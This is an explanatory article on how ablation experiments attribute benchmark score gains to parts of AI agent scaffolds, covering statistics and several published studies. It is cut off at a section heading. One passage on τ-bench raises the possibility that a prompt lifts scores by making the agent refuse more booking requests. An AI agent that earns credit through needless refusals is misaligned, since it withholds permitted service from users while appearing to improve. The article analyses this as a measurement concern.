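# What evidence shows that one part of an AI agent's scaffold raised its score

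## Scaffolds, components and what an ablation measures

A language model agent is a program that uses a large language model to work through a task over many steps. The model only takes in and produces text. The agent's scaffold is the software around the model, including its prompts. It gives the model instructions, runs the commands the model requests, returns the results and ends the session. Developers test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking each attempt, and revise the scaffold to try to raise the score. A higher score after a revision may come from the new tool or prompt, which usually gets the credit, but it may also come from other changes made at the same time or from chance.

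Writers on agents use "scaffold" and "harness" in different ways. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts open models, uses "scaffolding" for what the model works from (instructions, tool descriptions, output format) and "harness" for the loop that calls the model and decides when to stop. It also notes that makers of coding agents often call the whole thing a harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from the company that develops the Claude models, treats the two words as synonyms and points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. The broad sense suits questions about scores because a score depends on both the instructions and the loop. An *evaluation* harness is the separate software that assigns tasks and grades the results.

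Anthropic illustrates agent testing with a small repair job. A program has a security flaw that appears when the password field is empty. The agent has to fix it, and automatic tests then check that the program rejects an empty password. A scaffold for this job might start with a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions at the start of every session, such as to work in a particular folder, change as little as possible and report when the fix is ready. Tools let the model open files, edit them and run tests. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and the scaffold executes it and adds the output to the text that the model receives next. Memory keeps earlier findings available, either in that running text or in a separate store, so that the agent does not have to search twice for the file that checks passwords. In a planning step, the model lists what it will do before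 it edits any code. In self-review, it checks its fix for mistakes, such as handling an empty password but not a missing one. A retry rule starts another attempt if the tests fail.

A component is any part of the scaffold that an experimenter can switch off or replace while the rest stays the same. The boundaries between components are partly a matter of choice. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the scaffold into six parts, including a control loop, a context manager and a verification layer. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) uses five: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection, which is a form of self-review. The same label can also cover different mechanisms. Planning in Liu's experiments is an instruction to break the task into sub-goals, whereas a scaffold that Anthropic built for long coding sessions has a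 separate planner agent, alongside a generator and an evaluator. A measured effect of "planning" therefore applies to the version tested, not to planning in general.

### Where ablation came from

In the nineteenth century the French physiologist Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' nervous systems and observed what the animals could no longer do. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, borrowed the term "ablation" from this kind of experiment in a 1974 tutorial on speech-recognition systems. Engineers had built every part of those systems but could not tell how much each one contributed to the result, and removing parts was a way to find out. *Experiments In Speech Understanding System Control* (Paxton, 1976) went beyond single removals and reports tests of a speech system under every combination of four design choices, with 60 simulated utterances for each combination.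 Paxton analysed the effect of each choice and how the choices affected one another.

Machine learning researchers later applied the method to neural networks, removing layers or input features and measuring how well the rest performed. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) compares this with neuroscience research on brains ranging from the fruit fly's to the human's. In *AutoAblation*, Sheikholeslami, Meister and colleagues (2021) say that removing one component per trial is perhaps the most common form of ablation. They also complain that much of the field considers ablation unnecessary, and that researchers may credit their own changes for a gain without measuring what each change did.

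A brain lesion is permanent, but an experimenter can restore one component of a scaffold, remove another and run the same tasks again. The system still has to work without the removed component, however. A coding agent can't run without a control loop, so the experimenter has to substitute a cruder one. Removing a component can also lower the score for reasons other than the loss of that component. If someone deletes the tool that runs tests but leaves the instruction to run them in the system prompt, the model will probably waste steps trying to use the missing tool. The drop in score will then combine the effect of losing the tool with the effect of the false instruction.

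### Effects and interactions

Suppose a scaffold has a set N of components, each of which can be on or off. Write S for the set of components that are on, and v(S) for the agent's average score with exactly those components, the model and the tasks staying the same. Then v(N) is the score of the full scaffold and v(∅) the score of the minimal one, which still has a loop and a short prompt. A component i has two obvious effects:

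- leave-one-out effect of i = v(N) − v(N without i)
- add-one-in effect of i = v({i}) − v(∅)

The interaction between two components a and b is the amount by which the effect of a changes when b is present:

- interaction of a and b = [v({a, b}) − v({b})] − [v({a}) − v(∅)]

Swapping a and b gives the same number. In an invented example, a coding agent has two optional components, a tool that runs tests and a self-review step, and its four possible scaffolds score as follows.

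| Active components | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Neither | 40% |
| Test tool | 50% |
| Self-review | 36% |
| Both | 60% |

The full scaffold, which adds self-review and a test tool to the minimal one, scores 20 points higher. Adding only self-review to the minimal scaffold lowers the score by 4 points, perhaps because the model sometimes reverses a correct fix when it has no test results. Removing self-review from the full scaffold lowers the score by 10 points, because a review that can use failing tests finds real mistakes. Two studies using these different methods would disagree about whether self-review helps, though both would have measured correctly. Adding the test tool to the minimal scaffold raises the score by 10 points, and removing it from the full scaffold lowers the score by 24. The add-one-in effects therefore sum to 6 points and the leave-one-out effects to 34, while the actual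 gain is 20.

These totals differ because of the interaction, which is (60 − 36) − (50 − 40) = 14 points. With two components, the add-one-in effects always sum to the total gain minus the interaction, and the leave-one-out effects sum to the total gain plus the interaction. The leave-one-out sum counts the 14 points twice because removing either component loses them. When the interaction is negative, the leave-one-out sum understates the total gain. For example, if two components catch the same bugs, removing either one can leave the score unchanged because the other still catches them, even though removing both would lower the score sharply.

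The number of the 20 points that "belong" to self-review therefore depends on the rule used to divide the shared part. One such rule is the Shapley value, which averages a component's effect over all orders in which the components could be added. A factorial design, which runs combinations of components, supplies the scores needed to calculate it.

### What a higher score can support

Reports of a better scaffold often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The first is that the agent scores higher with the new scaffold than with the old one. The second is that a particular component caused the increase. The third is that the component would also raise scores with other models and on other tasks.

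To support the claim about the whole system, a developer needs only two scores on the same benchmark that differ by more than chance would explain. This evidence may well be enough for a customer choosing between two agents.

To show that a component caused a gain, the experimenter has to keep everything else the same. Suppose the team behind the password-fixing agent adds a test tool and, in the same release, rewrites the system prompt, raises the step limit and moves to a newer model. Each extra change is a confound, something that changed along with the component and could explain the gain. A component can also introduce a confound itself. A review step, for example, makes the model produce more text, and the agent might have gained as much by using that text for a second attempt. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) criticises papers that combine many tweaks without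 proper ablations, and notes that sometimes only one of the changes is responsible for the improvement.

Holding the model fixed removes one large confound. Guo and colleagues credit *SWE-agent* (2024), a paper on a coding agent of that name, with first showing empirically that redesigning the interface between model and computer can raise an unchanged model's score. Such a comparison measures the effect of the whole interface, and isolating the effect of one part takes further experiments. Even a clean ablation doesn't explain how a part works, and *Troubling Trends* calls ablation neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method. In the invented example, removing self-review establishes that the step matters to the full scaffold, but the step might work by exposing errors or merely by making the model write more before it finishes.

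Even a sound causal result may not transfer to another model or set of tasks. Liu added a reflection prompt to a tool-using agent on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step reasoning questions. The score, which measures word overlap with the right answer from 0 to 1, fell by 0.072 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and rose by 0.072 with the 70-billion-parameter version. Ten repetitions confirmed the fall, but the rise rests on a single run of 100 questions. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, first found a similar dependence. They had three coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, then replaced the model behind all three with a larger one. An agent called pi gained clearly more than the other two, but when the researchers scored the same programs on flights from a later year, they could no longer distinguish pi's advantage from chance.

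### Chance in the score

A benchmark is a sample of tasks, so one system can outscore another by chance. If an agent solves a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). This is roughly how far the measured score typically lies from the score on all tasks of the same kind. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives this formula and extends it to comparisons between two systems. For 100 tasks and a pass rate of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 10 points to either side of the measured score.

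The difference between two scores includes the uncertainty of both. If two scaffolds each solved about half their tasks on separate samples of 100, the standard error of the difference would be √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points, and the difference would have to reach about 14 points to meet the usual 95% standard. In the invented example, adding self-review to the test tool raised the score by 10 points, which would not meet that standard.

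Suppose instead that both scaffolds ran on the same 100 tasks. Both solved 48 and both failed 38, while only the scaffold with self-review solved another 12 and only the one without it solved the other 2. The gap is still 10 points, but its standard error is now about 3.6 points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 3 to 17 points. This paired comparison is more precise because much of the variation in scores comes from differences in task difficulty, which cancel when both scaffolds face the same tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares it to two students' exam results: a 10-point lead means more if both sat the same paper than if one sat last year's, which may have been easier. Miller shows that pairing helps more when the two systems agree more on which tasks are easy, and two versions of a scaffold around one model should agree a good deal. Interactions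 are harder to estimate precisely because each combines four scores. If each score came from a separate sample of 100 tasks, the 14-point interaction in the example would have a standard error of about 10 points.

Wang distinguishes data noise, which comes from the choice of tasks, from prediction noise, the variation between a model's answers to the same task. A language model normally picks each next piece of text at random from a range of likely ones, and in an agent a small early difference, such as which file it opens first, changes what it reads afterwards. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in two scaffolds ten times each, at two settings of randomness, on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The highest and lowest scores among ten runs of the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points,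 and attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text.

Setting the randomness, or "temperature", to zero did not make the runs identical, because rounding in parallel arithmetic and the way servers batch requests still vary. It could also change the agent under test. In one scaffold, the model DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise for much the same reason.

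A steady average can hide much of this variation. Six runs of *SWE-agent* each scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, but together they solved 32.7% of the tasks, so many tasks must have been solved in some runs but not in others. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka repeated their flight-delay task 52 times for each of six pairings of agent and model, and a typical pairing's scores varied more between runs than the average scores varied between pairings. With three runs per pairing, the weaker of two pairings came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

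Repeating every task and averaging the results reduces prediction noise, and it works best when combined with pairing. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models must differ by 11 points to pass the usual significance test if the comparison uses neither method, 8 points if it uses either one, and 2 to 4 points if it uses both. Averaging does not reduce data noise, and a benchmark's tasks may not all be independent of one another. On DROP, a reading test in which many questions share a passage, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error. Treating coding tasks as independent when they come from a handful of software projects can understate the standard error in the same way.

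## The usual ablation table: removing one component at a time

Papers on agents commonly support claims about components with an ablation table. The top row gives the full scaffold's score, and each row below gives the score with one component removed. The drop from the top row is the leave-one-out effect, which readers tend to take for the component's share of the credit. For a scaffold with n components, the table needs only n + 1 configurations, while testing every combination needs 2ⁿ. With five components, that is 6 configurations rather than 32.

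### The SWE-agent interface

Researchers at Princeton built the coding agent SWE-agent in 2024 on the idea that a language model, like a human programmer, works better with software suited to it. The agent tries to fix reported bugs in Python projects so that the projects' tests pass. Besides the Linux command line, or shell, the model has a file viewer that shows 100 numbered lines at a time. An edit command replaces a range of those lines and displays the result, but discards the change if a linter, a program that checks code for errors such as bad indentation, finds a serious mistake. Search commands return a short list of matches, or a request for a narrower query if there are more than 50. The scaffold also shortens all but the last five outputs to one line each, and the prompt includes a demonstration of how to solve a task.

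*SWE-agent* reports ablations with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. The full scaffold solved 18.0% of them.

| Part | Variant | Tasks solved | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | Edit command without the linter | 15.0% | 3.0 |
| Editing | No edit command | 10.3% | 7.7 |
| Search | No search commands | 15.7% | 2.3 |
| Search | Matches shown one at a time | 12.0% | 6.0 |
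| File viewer | 30 lines at a time | 14.3% | 3.7 |
| File viewer | Whole file at once | 12.7% | 5.3 |
| History | All earlier outputs kept in full | 15.0% | 3.0 |
| Demonstration | None | 16.3% | 1.7 |

The largest drop came from removing the edit command, plausibly because the model then had to rewrite whole files or use a text-substitution program that handles multi-line changes badly, and neither method showed it the result. The search results are more surprising, because the model did better with no search commands than with ones that showed matches one at a time. With those, it tended to step through every match until it reached the $4 limit per task or filled its context. List-style search therefore scored 2.3 points higher than no search commands and 6.0 points higher than one-at-a-time search.

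The table gives one score per variant and no confidence intervals. If two scores on 300 tasks are treated as separate samples, the standard error of their difference is about 3 points, so a drop has to reach about 6 points to be distinguishable from chance. The drop from removing the edit command is well above that, and the drop from using one-at-a-time search barely reaches it. A paired analysis might show that some of the smaller drops are also distinguishable from chance, but the table doesn't include one. All the drops are measured from the same full-scaffold score, so if that score was high by chance, every drop is inflated.

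The paper's introduction reports a 10.7-point gain over an agent with only the shell, but that agent had no demonstration and the full SWE-agent did. With a demonstration, the shell agent solved 11.0% of tasks. Together with the ablation that removes SWE-agent's demonstration, these results form a small factorial design in which each agent is tested with and without a demonstration.

| | No demonstration | Demonstration |
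|---|---|---|
| Shell only | 7.3% | 11.0% |
| Special interface | 16.3% | 18.0% |

The interface raised the score by 9.0 points without a demonstration and by 7.0 with one, an interaction of −2.0. Adding both the interface and the demonstration raised it by 10.7 points. Even the fairer figure of 7.0 is hard to divide among the parts of the interface, since removing the edit command alone lowered the score by 7.7. An agent with the special viewer and search but no edit command did no better than one with only the shell.

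### The same team's agent without the interface

In 2025 the SWE-agent team released mini-SWE-agent, an agent of about 100 lines of code that uses only the shell. In its launch post, the team reported that the agent solved 65% of SWE-bench Verified with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic had reported 70% for the same model in its own unpublished scaffold. A later version of the project's page, *mini swe agent*, lists 74% with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. SWE-bench now uses mini-SWE-agent to compare models because the agent has no special tools that might favor one model.

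The team's explanation is that developers had optimised the models of 2024 for chat, so scaffolds had to make up for what the models lacked, whereas developers trained those of 2025 for agentic coding. That is plausible, and the scores do show that a newer model can do well without an edit command. But they don't measure how much an edit command would add to Claude Sonnet 4's score, because the model, the tasks and the whole scaffold all changed between the 2024 ablations and the 2025 result. The 5-point gap to Anthropic's figure doesn't measure it either, because it compares two complete scaffolds. To measure it, someone would have to repeat the 2024 ablations with a newer model, since the 7.7-point result comes from GPT-4 Turbo in one scaffold.

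### Four significant drops and no ranking

Woo, Lee and Huang (2026), in *YouRA*, tested their ablations more thoroughly than most of the older tables allow. YouRA is an agent that takes a topic in machine learning, runs experiments on it and writes a paper. The researchers removed four components in turn:

- a persistent record of hypotheses, results and evidence;
- a separate controller, which decides whether to continue, retry or start again;
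- reflection, which turns failed experiments into written lessons and sends the project back for redesign;
- a layer of external tools.

The ablation compared the full system with versions that each lacked one component, using three Claude models on ten research tasks. This gave 30 matched pairs of scores for each component. Four language models graded every resulting paper from 1 to 10.

The significance test uses the 30 differences. If a component had no effect, each difference would have been equally likely to have the opposite sign. A program flipped the signs at random 100,000 times and counted how often the average was at least as far from zero as the observed one. The researchers then corrected the p-values for having run four tests.

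| Removed component | Average drop | Corrected p-value | Full system better / worse / tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| External tools | 1.13 | below 0.001 | 20 / 5 / 5 |
| Persistent record | 1.13 | 0.004 | 22 / 8 / 0 |
| Controller | 1.12 | 0.003 | 22 / 6 / 2 |
| Reflection | 0.87 | 0.007 | 17 / 11 / 2 |

All four components matter to the full system. Reflection has the least consistent effect, since the system without it did better in 11 of the 30 pairs and the average depends on large losses in some of the others.

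The table doesn't establish that reflection matters least. Woo and colleagues also tested this, by comparing the drops with one another. Comparing two drops amounts to comparing the two reduced systems, because the full system's score cancels out. The largest difference was 0.27 points, and none of the six comparisons was close to significant after correction. Three of the drops are within 0.01 of each other, too close for any realistic amount of extra data to rank them. The size of a drop also depends on the model. Removing the controller lowered the score by 1.82 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 0.35 with the newer Sonnet 4.6.

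The paper's abstract calls the contributions "separable", but removing one component at a time can't show that. The four drops add up to 4.25 points. The full system averages 4.57 on a scale that starts at 1, so removing all four components could lower the average by at most 3.57 points. Unless the drops are overestimates, some of the estimated loss must be counted more than once.

MLR-Agent, a rival system with a simpler design, scores 0.85 points lower on average than the full YouRA. Removing any single component from YouRA lowers its score by at least that much, which leaves it no better than a rival built without the whole architecture. This is probably because the later stages of YouRA rely on the missing component. For example, they read the persistent record to decide what the finished paper may claim. A drop like this combines the component's own contribution with the damage its absence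 does to the parts designed around it.

### What "without" means

Similar row labels in an ablation table can describe quite different experiments. In YouRA, "without the record" means that the model gets a short summary of the project at each stage instead of the full record. "Without the controller" is a larger change. In the full system, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 is the controller and a Claude model does the research. In the version without the controller, the Claude session makes the controller's decisions itself, using simple checks on whether files exist. The score dropped by 1.12 points, which might be due to losing a separate controller or to losing a second model. Testing a version with Claude as the separate controller would distinguish between the two.

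*Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes its substitutions in an appendix. The system it presents, BenchHarness, turns existing datasets into new benchmarks on request. A design agent splits the request into subtasks, a grounding agent finds and inspects suitable data, and an executor writes the questions in stages. A refinement round then produces harder questions based on a model's mistakes on the first version. The table below shows the share of questions that passed the system's final review, averaged over three benchmarks.

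| Label | What the researchers did | Questions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | | 76.7% |
| Without design | Treated the whole request as one subtask | 41.0% |
| Without grounding | Chose datasets by text matching, with no inspection or plan | 53.2% |
| Without executor | Had a simpler agent write and check questions with the same tools | 18.8% |
| Without refinement | Skipped the round | 67.7% |

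Only the last row simply deletes a component. The executor needs a stand-in because the system would otherwise produce no questions. Its 58-point drop is the gap between an elaborate workflow and one particular simple agent, and a better simple agent would shrink it. The elaborate workflow also reviews and repairs its questions before the final review. Since each row has a different stand-in, we can't rank the components by the size of their drops here either.

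Deleting a component measures what the scaffold loses when nothing else does its job. Replacing it with something simpler tests whether the added complexity helps, which is usually more useful for judging a complicated component, as long as the replacement is reasonable. The one-at-a-time search in SWE-agent shows how a poor replacement can make a component look better than it is.

An ablation also has to measure what the component is meant to improve. Refinement is meant to make questions harder, but the ablation measures only their quality and acceptance. Language-model judges scored the versions without refinement about as high on quality as the full system, and sometimes higher. These scores don't show that refinement is useless, because they don't measure difficulty.

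Another component can also hide the loss caused by removing one. For a benchmark on artworks, removing the executor lowered the judges' score for valid answers only from 98.9 to 98.2 out of 100, but it lowered the share of accepted questions from 72.0% to 15.5%. The final review had presumably removed most of the bad questions before the judges saw them.

### Removing parts from a frozen scaffold

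In *Learning Meta-Skills for Agent Harness Design in Test-Time AI4AI* (2026), Qian, Zhu and colleagues had one model, GPT-5.6-Sol, write a scaffold for each task, and a second model then worked inside it. On NewtonBench, a benchmark where agents run simulated experiments to discover physical laws, they froze these scaffolds and reran all 292 test tasks with parts removed. One variant lacked the controller, which sets the phases of the work and the tools available in each. The other lacked both memory and the rules that select which parts of its history the model sees.

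| Model at work | Default scaffold | Full scaffold | No controller | No memory or history rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 55.5% | 68.8% | 55.5% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 54.1% | 63.7% | 58.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.4% | 50.7% | 49.7% | 54.1% |

Removing the controller lowered Gemini's score by 13.36 points, with a 95% interval from 8.2 to 18.5. Qwen's score fell by 4.79 points and GPT-OSS's by 1.03, but both intervals include zero, as do the intervals for all three changes from removing memory and history rules. Only the Gemini controller result is firm evidence that a component matters. The table does not show that Gemini needs controllers more than Qwen does in general, because GPT-5.6-Sol wrote different controllers for the two models.

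Without its controller, Gemini scored exactly the same as in the default scaffold. Nobody tested a scaffold with the controller alone, so this result doesn't show that the controller produced the entire gain. The custom tools and checks may raise the score a good deal, but only when a controller calls them at the right moment. In that case, removing either the controller or the tools would erase the whole gain, and a leave-one-out table would credit each with all of it.

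The full scaffold raised GPT-OSS's score by 11.3 points, yet removing either the controller or the memory lowered it by no more than about 1 point. The gain may come from parts that stayed in place, such as the instructions, custom tools and checks on submissions. Or it may come from something the controller and the memory both provide, such as a reminder of which experiments the model has already run, so that having either one is enough. Removing both at once would help distinguish these explanations. Qian and colleagues did remove memory and the history rules together, which guards against overlap between those two but doesn't show which of them matters.

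### Retuning after a removal

Freezing the scaffold keeps everything else the same, as a causal comparison requires. It also means that the remaining parts keep settings that someone chose with the missing component in place. Write θ for the adjustable settings, such as prompt wording and step limits, and θ* for the values that give the full scaffold N its best score. Two different drops then exist for a component i:

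- frozen drop = v(N, θ*) − v(N without i, θ*)
- retuned drop = v(N, θ*) − the highest v(N without i, θ) over all settings θ

The retuned drop can't be larger than the frozen one, except by chance, because the search over θ can choose θ*. The frozen drop measures how much the score falls if a component fails in a finished agent, but it is likely to be too high for deciding whether the component was worth building.

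The SWE-agent ablations are of the frozen kind. The developers had chosen the viewer's size, the history rule and the model's temperature by testing eight combinations on 37 separate tasks, all with the complete interface. With the chosen history rule and temperature, GPT-4 Turbo solved 15.1% of those tasks with a 100-line viewer and 10.8% with a 200-line one. With Claude 3 Opus, three combinations tied for first, including one with the 200-line viewer and the full history. The best settings for one version of an agent evidently need not be the best for another, and nobody knows which viewer size would have suited an agent without the edit command.

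In *Beyond Prompts*, Zhao, Ruan and colleagues (2026) let the rest of the system adapt after they removed a part. Their program, PRISM, developed at Airbnb, searches for better prompts and for small checks that run whenever an agent calls a tool. They switched off one part of the search at a time and reran the whole search, up to 16 times per variant, so that each variant could find the best scaffold it could reach. They measured every result on tasks the search had not used.

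On simulated customer service tasks for a shop, PRISM's full search raised the agent's score by 14.9 points over a standard scaffold. Removing the step that sorts failures into those to fix in the prompt and those to fix with a check reduced this gain by 9.5 points. Letting the checks take any form, instead of three permitted ones, reduced it by 10.2 points, and removing crossover, the step that combines two promising scaffolds, reduced it by 10.3. Two other removals reduced it by about 2 points each. Zhao and colleagues give most of the credit to the sorting and the permitted forms because only those two made a large difference on all three of their benchmarks, but on the shop tasks alone, crossover deserves as much credit.

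The five drops on the shop tasks add up to 34.1 points, more than twice the gain they are supposed to explain. On a test of function calling, the drops add up to 26.7 points, against a gain of 14.2. The double counting therefore remains after retuning, because the parts of the search depend on one another. Crossover, for example, can only combine good repairs if the other parts have found some.

Removing components in pairs would show where the overlap lies. Adding the score drops from removing each component alone, then subtracting the drop from removing both, gives the pair's interaction when the rest of the scaffold is in place. For five components, testing every pair adds ten configurations to the usual six, and the total of 16 is half the 32 that a full factorial design needs.

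## The "think" tool: a gain shared between a tool and its prompt

With two components, four scores are enough to calculate each one's effect and the interaction between them. In 2025 Anthropic reported a large gain from a new tool and a new prompt, but published only three of the four scores, so readers can't calculate how much of the gain came from each.

The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's *The "think" tool* explains that the model calls the tool with a piece of text, the thought, and the scaffold adds that text to the log. The tool fetches no information and changes no data. It lets the model stop between actions and check whether it has what it needs to go on. Anthropic distinguishes this from extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it starts to respond.

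Anthropic tested the "think" tool on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service conversations in which a second language model plays the customer. The agent has tools for looking up and changing bookings, and must follow a policy with rules such as a ban on modifying basic economy tickets. An attempt succeeds if the database ends in the right state. On some tasks, the agent's replies must also contain a required piece of text.

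Anthropic reported results on the 50 airline tasks for four configurations: the standard agent, extended thinking alone, the think tool alone, and the think tool with an "optimized prompt". This prompt told the model that, before acting or replying, it should use the tool to list the rules that apply, check for missing information and verify that the planned action complies with policy. It also contained two worked examples. The success rates for the three configurations without extended thinking were as follows:

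| | Standard prompt | Optimized prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No think tool | 0.370 | not reported |
| Think tool | 0.404 | 0.570 |

The tool alone added 0.034, and the prompt added another 0.166 with the tool in place. The score for the prompt without the tool is missing. If that score is x, the interaction between the tool and the prompt is (0.570 − x) − (0.404 − 0.370), or 0.536 − x. The explanation for the total gain of 0.200 could therefore be very different depending on x.

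| Score with the prompt alone | Interaction | Shapley value of the tool | Shapley value of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 0.166 | 0.117 | 0.083 |
| 0.54 | −0.004 | 0.032 | 0.168 |

If x is 0.37, the prompt does nothing without the tool, and almost all of the gain comes from their interaction. This could happen if the model needs a private place to write out its checks and would otherwise have to show them to the customer or skip them. If x is 0.54, the prompt produces nearly all of the gain, and the tool adds about the same small amount with or without it. That is also plausible, because the prompt's worked examples restate airline rules on free bags and payment methods, which a model could apply without writing a separate thought. The tool's Shapley value is more than half of the gain in the first case and about a sixth in the second.

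Anthropic's comparison with extended thinking has a similar gap. The tool with the optimized prompt did much better than extended thinking, which scored 0.412 without that prompt. The tool without the prompt scored 0.404, almost the same. So the airline results give no reason to prefer the tool to extended thinking when both have the same prompt.

### Two baselines for the same agent

The text of Anthropic's post gives 0.370 for the baseline and 0.570 for the best configuration, but the results table, in a copy saved in July 2025, gives 0.332 and 0.584. The 0.404 for the tool alone appears only in the table, so the two-by-two layout above combines figures from both places. With the table's figures throughout, the total gain is 0.252, the tool alone adds 0.072, and the interaction is 0.512 − x, which still depends just as much on the missing score x.

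The post doesn't explain the discrepancy. The table's four airline success rates correspond to whole numbers of successes in 250 attempts, five at each of 50 tasks. A rate of 0.370 would require 92.5 successes, so the text probably describes a different set of runs. *Budget for Reasoning to the Token*, an article on the model's launch, gives an airline score of 58.4%, which matches the table, and compares it with 54.2% for OpenAI's o1. Claude's lead depended on its scaffold, since the same model scored only 40.4% with the tool but no optimized prompt.

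The table's pass^k figures, which give the probability that k attempts at the same task all succeed, can also be used to estimate how much of each gain could be chance. If one attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, two both succeed with probability p², so pass^1 minus pass^2 is the average across tasks of p(1 − p), the variance of a single attempt. The average variance is 0.404 − 0.254 = 0.150 with the tool alone and 0.332 − 0.206 = 0.126 for the baseline. With 250 attempts per configuration, the standard error of the difference in pass^1 is √((0.150 + 0.126)/250), or about 0.033.

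The tool's gain of 0.072 therefore has a 95% interval of about 0.01 to 0.14 for these 50 tasks, and the interval for airline tasks in general would be wider. Adding the prompt to the tool raised the score by a further 0.180, with an interval of about 0.11 to 0.25. The evidence that the prompt helps an agent that has the tool is much stronger than the evidence that the tool helps by itself.

Anthropic also concluded that the tool made the agent more consistent, because the improvement lasted up to k = 5. This holds only for the tool with the prompt, with which the agent solved 34% of tasks in all five trials, compared with 10% for both the tool alone and the baseline.

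Anthropic reported no score with an optimized prompt for τ-bench's retail tasks, which have a simpler policy. The tool alone raised the score from 0.783 to 0.812, while extended thinking scored 0.770. If Anthropic again made five attempts at each of the 115 tasks, the standard error of the tool's 0.029 gain is about 0.017, so the 95% confidence interval includes zero.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline tasks, more than either of Anthropic's baselines, because many of the tasks should leave the database unchanged. A prompt that makes the model check the policy before acting could therefore raise the score largely by making it refuse more requests. Some of those refusals would be correct, but the gain would then come from caution rather than from better reasoning through complicated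 bookings. Scoring the tasks that require a change separately would distinguish these two sources of improvement. *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a Princeton leaderboard page, also lists known faults in 24 of the 50 tasks, including wrong answer keys, so some changes in behaviour may have earned or lost points for the wrong reason.

### A large effect size for a small gain

Anthropic also compared SWE-bench scores from 30 samples with the tool and 144 without it, and found an average improvement of 1.6%, presumably meaning percentage points. The post gives the effect size as a Cohen's d of 1.47. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual samples, and by a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.8 is large.

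A gain of 1.6 points can be "large" in this sense because the samples must be runs through the whole benchmark, whose averages vary much less than results on single tasks. Dividing 1.6 by the d of 1.47 gives a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. If each sample were a single task, scored 0 or 100, the standard deviation at a success rate of about 62% would be nearly 49 points and d would be only 0.03. Bjarnason and colleagues also found a standard deviation of 1.1 points in ten runs of the model Devstral-2, which averaged 63.5%.

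So d compares the gain with the noise between runs, which shows how easy the gain is to detect, not how useful the tool is. On a benchmark with more tasks of the same kind, the run averages would vary less and d would be larger, even if the tool still added 1.6 points, or 8 more repairs in a set of 500 tasks.

The gain itself is well measured. The reported t statistic of 6.71 implies a standard error of about 0.24 points and a 95% interval from roughly 1.1 to 2.1 points, assuming the two groups of runs differed in nothing else. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical noise between runs, an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gain requires about 9 runs per agent, and the same chance of detecting a 1-point gain requires 36. The smaller group here had 30 runs, which was enough to detect the gain.

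But this comparison doesn't fully separate the tool from a prompt either. A model learns what a tool is for from its description, and Anthropic rewrote the description for SWE-bench to advise the model to brainstorm several ways of fixing a bug and assess which would be simplest and most effective. Removing the tool also removes this advice, so the 1.6-point gain comes from both the tool and the advice.

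### Controls that would divide the credit

Filling the empty cell would require running the airline agent with the optimized prompt and no think tool. The prompt would need rewording, since it tells the model to use that tool. One version could ask the model to write the same checks in its ordinary text before each action, and another could ask it to make them without writing anything. If the first scored 0.54 and the second 0.37, the agent would need written reasoning but not a special tool for it.

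Testing the prompt alone would not separate the effects of its length, its checklist and its airline rules. An inert control, like those researchers have used for reasoning prompts, would keep the length, the layout and the mentions of the tool but replace the advice and examples with irrelevant text. If the agent still scored near 0.57, the content of the advice could not be responsible for the gain. Another version could keep the checklist but remove the rules on bags and payments, to test whether the model benefits from advice on how to think or from reading part of the policy twice.

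The tool needs a similar control because it makes the model write more. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, Moghe and Chin (2026) tested a think tool in an agent that solves puzzles made of coloured grids. Several copies of the model DeepSeek V3.2, with its built-in thinking switched off, describe the pattern in a few example grids, and another copy writes a program to reproduce it. Removing the tool from the program-writing stage lowered the share of 400 puzzles solved within two answers from 57.50% to 51.75% and cut the cost by 32%. Moghe and Chin acknowledge that the test doesn't separate the value of a scratchpad from that of the extra text. In a compute-matched baseline, the saved money could go to more copies looking for patterns, which was the most effective use of a larger budget in their other experiments. With an inert version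 of the tool, the model could copy out earlier results at the same length instead of reasoning about them.

Substitutes of this kind can reverse the conclusion of a plain ablation. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026) studied an agent that turns questions into database queries. One of its tools both performs an operation and shows the model part of the database. Removing the tool takes away both functions, so the experiment added a read-only substitute that restored only the information. In some cases the plain ablation found no significant effect because two large, opposite effects cancelled out. In others the tool seemed essential, but the agent did better with the substitute than with the tool.

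### When a newer model no longer needs the component

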